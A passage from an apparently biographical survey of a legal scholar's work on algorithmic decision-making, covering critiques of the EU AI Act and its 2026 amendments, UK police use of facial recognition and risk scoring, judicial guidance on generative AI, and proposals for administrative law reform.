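The proposal gave much of this work to the provider, the company or public body that develops a system or has it developed. Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to identify risks, reduce them and judge whether what remained was "acceptable". Toys and machines are regulated in a similar way, but a provider that wants to sell a police risk tool has an interest in finding its risks acceptable, and may know little about the presumption of innocence. The response gives the example of a tool built to find teenagers who need therapy to keep them from reoffending. Officials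 then use its scores to help decide on benefits or school places, including for teenagers with no conviction. It is unclear whether this would count as misuse, or who would decide.

They also found the data rules too weak. Article 10 required providers to state their assumptions about what the data measured, but did not require those assumptions to be reasonable or public. A police force could therefore still treat arrests as a measure of crime.

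Article 14 required human oversight, which the authors doubted would overcome automation bias. They cite Viogén, a Spanish system for predicting domestic violence. They say that of fifteen women killed in 2014, fourteen had reported their attacker and still received a low or unspecified risk rating. This is alarming, but it is hard to judge the tool without knowing how many women with the same rating came to no harm, or what officers would have decided on their own. The example also shows that missed cases can be fatal, which is a difficulty for Yeung and Harkens's later preference for erring towards release, even with their exception for victims of domestic violence.

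The authors thought some uses of AI should be banned entirely. The proposal banned live facial recognition by police in public places, but they said the exceptions were so wide that it barely deserved to be called a prohibition. One exception let police search for suspects in many offences with a maximum sentence of three years or more. For software that sorts people by physical traits or claims to read their emotions, the proposal mostly required only that people be told about it. The authors considered emotion recognition pseudoscience and could not see how the police could ever show that it was necessary.

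They also questioned the proposal's focus on "AI". For someone who loses a benefit, it makes little difference whether the software learned a pattern or applied a rule that an official wrote. They discussed a broader "Algorithms Act" as one option. The final Act kept the focus on AI, and its recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. Some of the government automation that Harkens had studied would therefore fall outside the Act, even if it applied in Britain.

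### Enforcement without the people affected

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Annex III of the proposal lists high-risk systems in areas such as policing, education and welfare. Under Article 43, most providers of these systems would carry out the assessment themselves, then attach the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods.

Smuha and colleagues point to the French company PIP, which sold over 400,000 breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone under the CE mark. Medical devices already involved outside assessors, known as notified bodies, so the authors reason that self-assessment would be even less reliable. This inference is fair, but PIP's fraud went undetected for years despite the involvement of a notified body, which weakens their proposal to have independent bodies check more systems before use.

 

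The proposal also gave no role to people affected by AI systems. Someone harmed by a system could not complain to the supervising authority, sue the provider for breaking the Act, or claim compensation under it. Data protection law already gave people a right to complain, and the directive on police data also let them go to court. Fines under the proposal might deter a provider, but they would not help a person wrongly flagged by a faulty system. Harkens made the same criticism in his Budapest lecture that October.

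The authors also doubted that national authorities would have the money and skills to enforce the Act. Three years of data protection enforcement had shown how much underfunding could undermine a strong law.

### No public say in the standards or the list

The last criticism concerns the European standards bodies that turn the Act's general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into technical specifications. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Consumer groups and charities can take part in writing standards, but they seldom have the staff or expertise, so industry tends to dominate. Harkens and his co-authors argue that setting a standard for acceptable bias or error is partly a political choice.

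They had similar concerns about the list of high-risk uses. The Commission could add to it after consulting experts, but had no duty to consult the public. It could also add uses only within eight existing areas, which excluded high-frequency financial trading, for example. In policing, the list covered tools that assess individuals but not those that predict where crime will happen. They wanted these tools added because sending more officers to a neighbourhood produces more recorded crime there, which then appears to justify sending more.

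### What the final Act contains

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The table compares the Act with the group's main recommendations. In the final Act, a "deployer" is an organisation, such as a police force, that uses a system.

| Subject | What the group wanted | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | A ban for police and other coercive public bodies; other uses at least high-risk | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Art. 5(1)(f)); other uses, including by police, are high-risk (Annex III, point 1) |
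| Live biometric identification in public | A ban for all coercive public bodies, with narrower exceptions | Bans it for law enforcement only; the exception for suspects now requires a listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years (Art. 5(1)(h)) |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban on live use by police in public; other uses high-risk | Bans inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exemption for law enforcement (Art. 5(1)(g)); sorting by sensitive traits is otherwise high-risk (Annex III, point 1) |
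| Social scoring | Clearer rules, possibly covering private companies | Ban covers public and private bodies (Art. 5(1)(c)) |
| Crime prediction | Place-based tools on the high-risk list | Does not list them; bans predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits (Art. 5(1)(d)) |
| Impact on rights | Independent scrutiny of necessity and proportionality | Public bodies and some private deployers assess the impact themselves and notify an authority (Art. 27) |
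| Complaints and redress | A right to both | Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority (Art. 85); no right to compensation |
| Explanation | Useful information for the people affected | A right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most Annex III systems (Art. 86) |
| Independent assessment | Outside checks on more high-risk systems | Self-assessment remains the rule for Annex III systems other than biometric ones (Art. 43) |
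| Standard-setting | A stronger voice for public-interest groups | The Commission consults an advisory forum that includes civil society (Arts. 40 and 67); standards bodies still write the standards |
| High-risk list | New areas and public consultation | The Commission can still add uses only within the existing areas (Art. 7) |

Several changes match what the group wanted, but there is no evidence that its response caused them. Others were asking for similar things, including the EU's data protection authorities, which had called in June 2021 for a ban on some biometric categorisation.

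The final Act follows the recommendations most closely on social scoring, complaints and explanations, and least closely on policing. It bans employers and schools from using emotion recognition but not the police, whose use of it Harkens and his co-authors had most wanted to stop. Police and migration authorities also register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see (Article 49).

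The ban on predicting offending goes beyond the group's request about place-based tools, but it does not apply when software supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A tool like HART, which scored people already under arrest largely on their criminal history, would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned. Harkens returned to the Act's treatment of policing in a 2025 chapter.

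The authors had also warned that providers would find creative ways to argue that their systems were not high-risk. Article 6(3) now lets a provider exempt a system on the list from the main requirements by deciding that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that decision and register the system. The exemption cannot cover systems that profile individuals, so it should not help the makers of personal risk scores.

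### The timetable in late 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but they have been delayed by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before that deadline. The main dates are now:

- **2 August 2026:** most other rules began to apply, including the rights to complain and to an explanation.
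- **2 December 2026:** new bans took effect on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, including police tools, will apply.
- **2 August 2028:** the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply.
- **2 August 2030:** high-risk systems that public authorities were already using must comply, even if nobody has significantly changed them.

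The 2030 deadline matters most for Harkens's subject, because a police force that adopts a risk tool before December 2027 and does not change its design may have until then to meet the requirements. The right to an explanation is also of limited use for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems do not apply until December 2027.

The European Union gave late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. Smuha and colleagues had worried that standards would be undemocratic, but the bigger problem so far has been the standards' lateness, which has delayed protections for the public.

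The Omnibus did not change the articles on complaints and explanations. It made rights assessments easier by letting deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment. The group had wanted the Commission to have the power to add prohibited practices, because it feared that new legislation could take years. Legislators used the Omnibus to add two within two years of the Act's entry into force, though the harm was unusually visible and few people would defend it.

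### The case for the product-safety approach

There is a good case for regulating AI partly as a product. A provider knows its system best and can fix a fault before it hurts people, whereas a court usually acts afterwards and for one claimant. Harkens's own work on evidence supports this. If people often cannot discover or prove an error, a right to sue will not help them much unless the provider was already required to test the system and keep records. The Act also does not replace human rights or data protection law, which people can still rely on in court.

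The philosopher Luciano Floridi viewed the proposal more favourably than the Birmingham group did, calling it a good starting point in *The European Legislation on AI* (2021). With Jakob Mökander and two others, he argued in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2022) that the proposal's checks could grow into a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. They too wanted stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves, so they differed from the Birmingham group mainly over how far the approach could be repaired.

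Raposo (2026), by contrast, criticises the Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and considers the Omnibus changes mostly cosmetic. On this view, the independent checks the Birmingham group wanted would add to a burden that is already too heavy. The group did not estimate what those checks would cost or whether there were enough qualified assessors to do them.

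The authors conceded that some of their proposals might not be possible under the Act's legal basis, which was mainly the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, together with its power over data protection. They asked the Commission to put those proposals into another law if necessary. They were probably too cautious about complaints and explanations, since the final Act added both on the same legal basis. There has been less progress on compensation. The authors had hoped that a separate law on AI liability would help, but the Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal for one in 2025.

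Smuha and Yeung, but not Harkens, assessed the final text in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a chapter written before the Omnibus. They see good reasons for scepticism because the Act still leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress, and they conclude that it may deliver far less than it promises. The new right to complain under Article 85 only partly addresses their concerns. Authorities must take complaints into account when supervising the market, but the Act does not entitle complainants to a remedy.

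## Strathclyde since 2022: policing, courts and the algorithmic state

Harkens still held his lectureship at Strathclyde in early 2026. He teaches administrative law to undergraduates and runs postgraduate modules on human rights and digital technologies and on power and accountability in an "algorithmic society". He also helped found the university's doctoral training centre in human rights-based decision-making, where he supervises PhD students. The university is giving the centre £132,000 from October 2023 to March 2027, and Harkens is one of six co-investigators.

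Public bodies that Harkens has advised on ADM tools include the Office for AI, a former UK government unit, and the Dutch Council of State, which comments on draft laws and is the country's highest general administrative court. His University of Strathclyde profile also lists a talk he gave on 12 December 2025 at a European Commission workshop on high-risk AI in biometrics, law enforcement, migration and justice.

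### Police decisions before trial

In *How algorithmic policing challenges fundamental rights protection in the EU* (2025), a chapter in a collection on AI and European law, Harkens described UK police forces as quickly becoming global pioneers in algorithmic tools for decisions before trial. The chapter covers live facial recognition, "hotspot" maps of where crime is likely, and predictions of whether a particular person will offend. Police can use these tools to decide whom to put under surveillance, stop, question, search, arrest or detain.

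Many people affected by such decisions never have a trial where they could contest them. If officers stop a man because of a hotspot map and then let him go, he may never learn that software played a part.

The word "pioneers" best fits the police's use of facial recognition. According to the University of Oxford's *United Kingdom* entry in an atlas of AI in criminal justice, police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure. They sent out facial recognition vans at least 256 times, up from 63 in 2023.

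The record of prediction tools is more mixed. Kent Police paid £100,000 a year for PredPol, an American program that forecast where crime would happen, and dropped it in 2018 because of the cost. A national project tried to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife. Its developers abandoned the model before any force used it, after problems including with its accuracy. Durham gave up HART in 2021. But British police are still interested in scoring individuals. Avon and Somerset Police have reportedly given risk scores to as many as 170,000 people over six years.

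The title of Harkens's chapter mentions lessons for the EU, but the abstract does not state them. A comparison with the AI Act suggests one. The Act applies different rules to live facial recognition, individual risk scores and hotspot maps, yet an officer might stop the same person based on any of them. A law that regulates each technology separately can therefore give that person very different protection against the same stop.

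British law on facial recognition has since moved in the police's favour. *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that a Divisional Court of the High Court upheld police use of the technology. The judges found that clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed its deployment, and said that a broad discretion is not automatically unlawful. In *Public law update* (New Law Journal, 2026), lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the ruling could have significant implications for other public authorities that use AI.

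The ruling makes it less likely that the courts will push Parliament to expressly authorise such tools, which Yeung and Harkens wanted. If a police force can satisfy judges with well-drafted safeguards, ministers have little legal reason to ask Parliament to vote on the tools. Supporters of the ruling could reply that public law should work this way, since the police lost *Bridges* in 2020 because their rules were too loose, and the court asked for tighter ones.

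### Judges and generative AI

In 2019, Harkens and Morison doubted that software could replace a judge. Their next joint chapter, *Generative AI and Courts in the UK* (2025), considers judges who remain in charge but use generative AI. It assesses the guidance that the judiciary of England and Wales issued on 12 December 2023, the first of its kind in the UK. They had finished the chapter by April 2025, and the university dates its publication to April 2026.

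In the guidance, the judiciary warned that AI tools may invent cases, quotations and legislation. Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told* describes a tax case that same month in which a litigant without a lawyer had cited nine cases, all generated by AI. The judiciary said that judges could properly ask unrepresented people whether they had used AI and how they had checked the results. It also alerted judges to deepfakes, and saw no reason why lawyers who used AI responsibly should normally have to mention it. Judges were to keep confidential information out of public chatbots and avoid relying on them for legal research.

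Brown and Spence (2024), in *The UK Courts and Tribunals Judiciary Issues Guidance to Judicial Office Holders*, describe the judiciary's AI guidance as non-binding, non-prescriptive and fairly high-level. The UK has no specific law on how courts or public authorities may use AI, so this guidance is the main source a judge can turn to. Harkens and Morison conclude that accurate and accountable judging requires more extensive and legally binding regulation.

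If a judge asks a chatbot to summarise the documents in a case and the summary leaves out one side's best argument, the judge may overlook that argument. The losing party can appeal if the judgment fails to deal with it, but will not know that a summary caused the omission unless the judge mentions it. A binding duty to disclose chatbot use would give that party something to investigate. Guidance can encourage judges to disclose, but a litigant cannot easily enforce guidance.

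There are reasons to be cautious about legislation, though. Judges already have to give reasons, and higher courts can correct their decisions, whatever software they used. Detailed rules from Parliament on how judges may read and write could also threaten judicial independence. Guidance is also quicker to change than an Act. The judiciary updated its guidance in October 2025, after judges gained access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat that April. An Act written for the chatbots of 2023 might have needed amending by then. Some of these objections would be weaker if Parliament set a few general duties, such as disclosure, and left the details to the judiciary.

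Harkens and Morison also argue that regular use of AI to make decisions will not only change individual procedures but challenge existing structures across the legal and political system. The way courts obtain their software is one example. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for the service that runs the courts, and it has set up a unit to spread AI through the justice system. Ministers are also frequent defendants in judicial review. If judges come to depend on software that a government department selects and pays for, the separation between courts and government may weaken, even if every judge uses the software carefully.

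That risk is plausible but still hypothetical. Government has long paid for judges' buildings, staff and computers without controlling their judgments, so a critic would have to explain why a chatbot is different. The best answer is probably that a chatbot's summary might affect how a judge understands the facts, which a building does not.

### The case for judicial use, and the evidence

Senior judges have made a practical case for AI. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, sees promise in tools that produce cheap transcripts, support people without lawyers and help judges refine their judgments. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described how judges already use AI to transcribe hearings, search emails and files, and check draft judgments for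 inconsistencies. They also use it to look for "jigsaw identification", where readers could identify someone by combining harmless-looking details in an anonymised judgment.

The last two uses are hard to object to, because the judge has already written a draft and can check any possible mistake the software finds in a minute. Summarising evidence is riskier, because a judge can only find what is missing by reading the original. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Copilot, in that case to summarise the parties' documents. The judge made every evaluative judgement personally.

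A person who waits years for a hearing has also suffered an injustice, and courts and tribunals have large backlogs. Sargeant accepts that a faster and more accessible system itself contributes to justice, and that chatbots could help people who cannot afford a lawyer to recognise that they have a legal problem.

Nobody yet knows how AI affects the people whose cases it is used in. Sargeant mapped 45 tools in use or development in administrative, civil and family justice, most of them for internal use, and found public evaluations for only a small minority. She found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. Developers and officials mostly measured how much time staff said they had saved and whether staff liked the results.

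Sargeant also found that no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had tested whether human oversight works. Judges and ministers treat that oversight as the main safeguard, though Morison and Harkens had warned in 2019 against taking comfort from it. Given Sargeant's finding, the burden of proof falls on those who rely on oversight, since they could test it. The finding doesn't prove Morison and Harkens right, because an untested safeguard may still work.

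Another problem is that most UK bodies use general-purpose commercial models, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Sargeant cites research in which models built for law were more reliable on UK legal tasks, and suspects that authorities bought what was commercially available rather than what the evidence supported. Other research in the review suggests that even limited use of AI in tribunals can make the process seem less fair to the public. A losing party who accepts a judgment partly because a person listened may be less willing to accept a faster one.

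The lack of evidence helps Harkens and Morison's case by undermining official confidence in AI, but it also weakens their case because it would make detailed binding rules hard to write well. A sensible first rule might therefore require courts and departments to evaluate their tools and publish the results, which would help with later decisions about what to allow.

### *The Algorithmic State* and law reform

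Harkens is writing a book called *The Algorithmic State: Power, Constitutionalism and the Future of Administrative Law* for the publisher Edward Elgar. In early 2026, the university still described it as work in progress. The title suggests that the book will bring together his work on police, courts and government departments.

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given people safeguards when an authority leaves a significant decision about them entirely to software. They can get information about the decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the outcome. Many of the tools Harkens studies only advise an official, so the new article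 does not apply to much of his subject.

Huq would fill the gap with the *Tameside* duty to gather the information needed for a proper decision, which Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens had also suggested in 2020. On this view, an official who relies heavily on a risk score must find out whether the tool suits the decision and how reliable it is. The duty is weak, however, because judges let the authority decide how much to inquire and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wonders whether that test is strict enough where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks it is, because the more an official relies on a tool, the less rational it becomes to know nothing about its reliability. Huq's approach needs no new legislation, but the claimant would still have to show what the official had failed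 to check.

More ambitious reform may come from the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector, an area the Commission calls "the most significant current challenge in public law". The commissioners agree with much of what Harkens has argued since 2020. They say that no specific legal framework governs these decisions, that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions.

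The project will start by identifying important systems across government and the legal barriers they face, then look for general solutions and work with particular departments. It could lead to an overall legal framework, separate reforms for individual departments or a guide to best practice. Authorities could ignore a guide, so a guide alone would disappoint Harkens if he wants for government what he and Morison want for the courts. The commissioners also want to remove legal obstacles to good automation, so the project may make some tools easier to adopt.

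Parliamentarians have called for faster action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) asked the government for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Yeung, not Harkens, was the committee's special adviser. The committee objected that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power to prevent harm. Limiting this practice would help a police force with an uncooperative supplier, though it should not excuse the force from its own public law duties. The same month, three MPs from different parties backed a call to regulate public sector AI in line with human rights, according to Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

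Scotland, where Harkens works, may take a different approach. The Scottish courts service said in April 2025 that it was not using AI for judicial decisions or considering doing so, but that August Police Scotland announced plans to introduce live facial recognition. The Law Commission has no remit in Scotland, but it intends to consult its Scottish counterpart on any proposals that Parliament might apply there.
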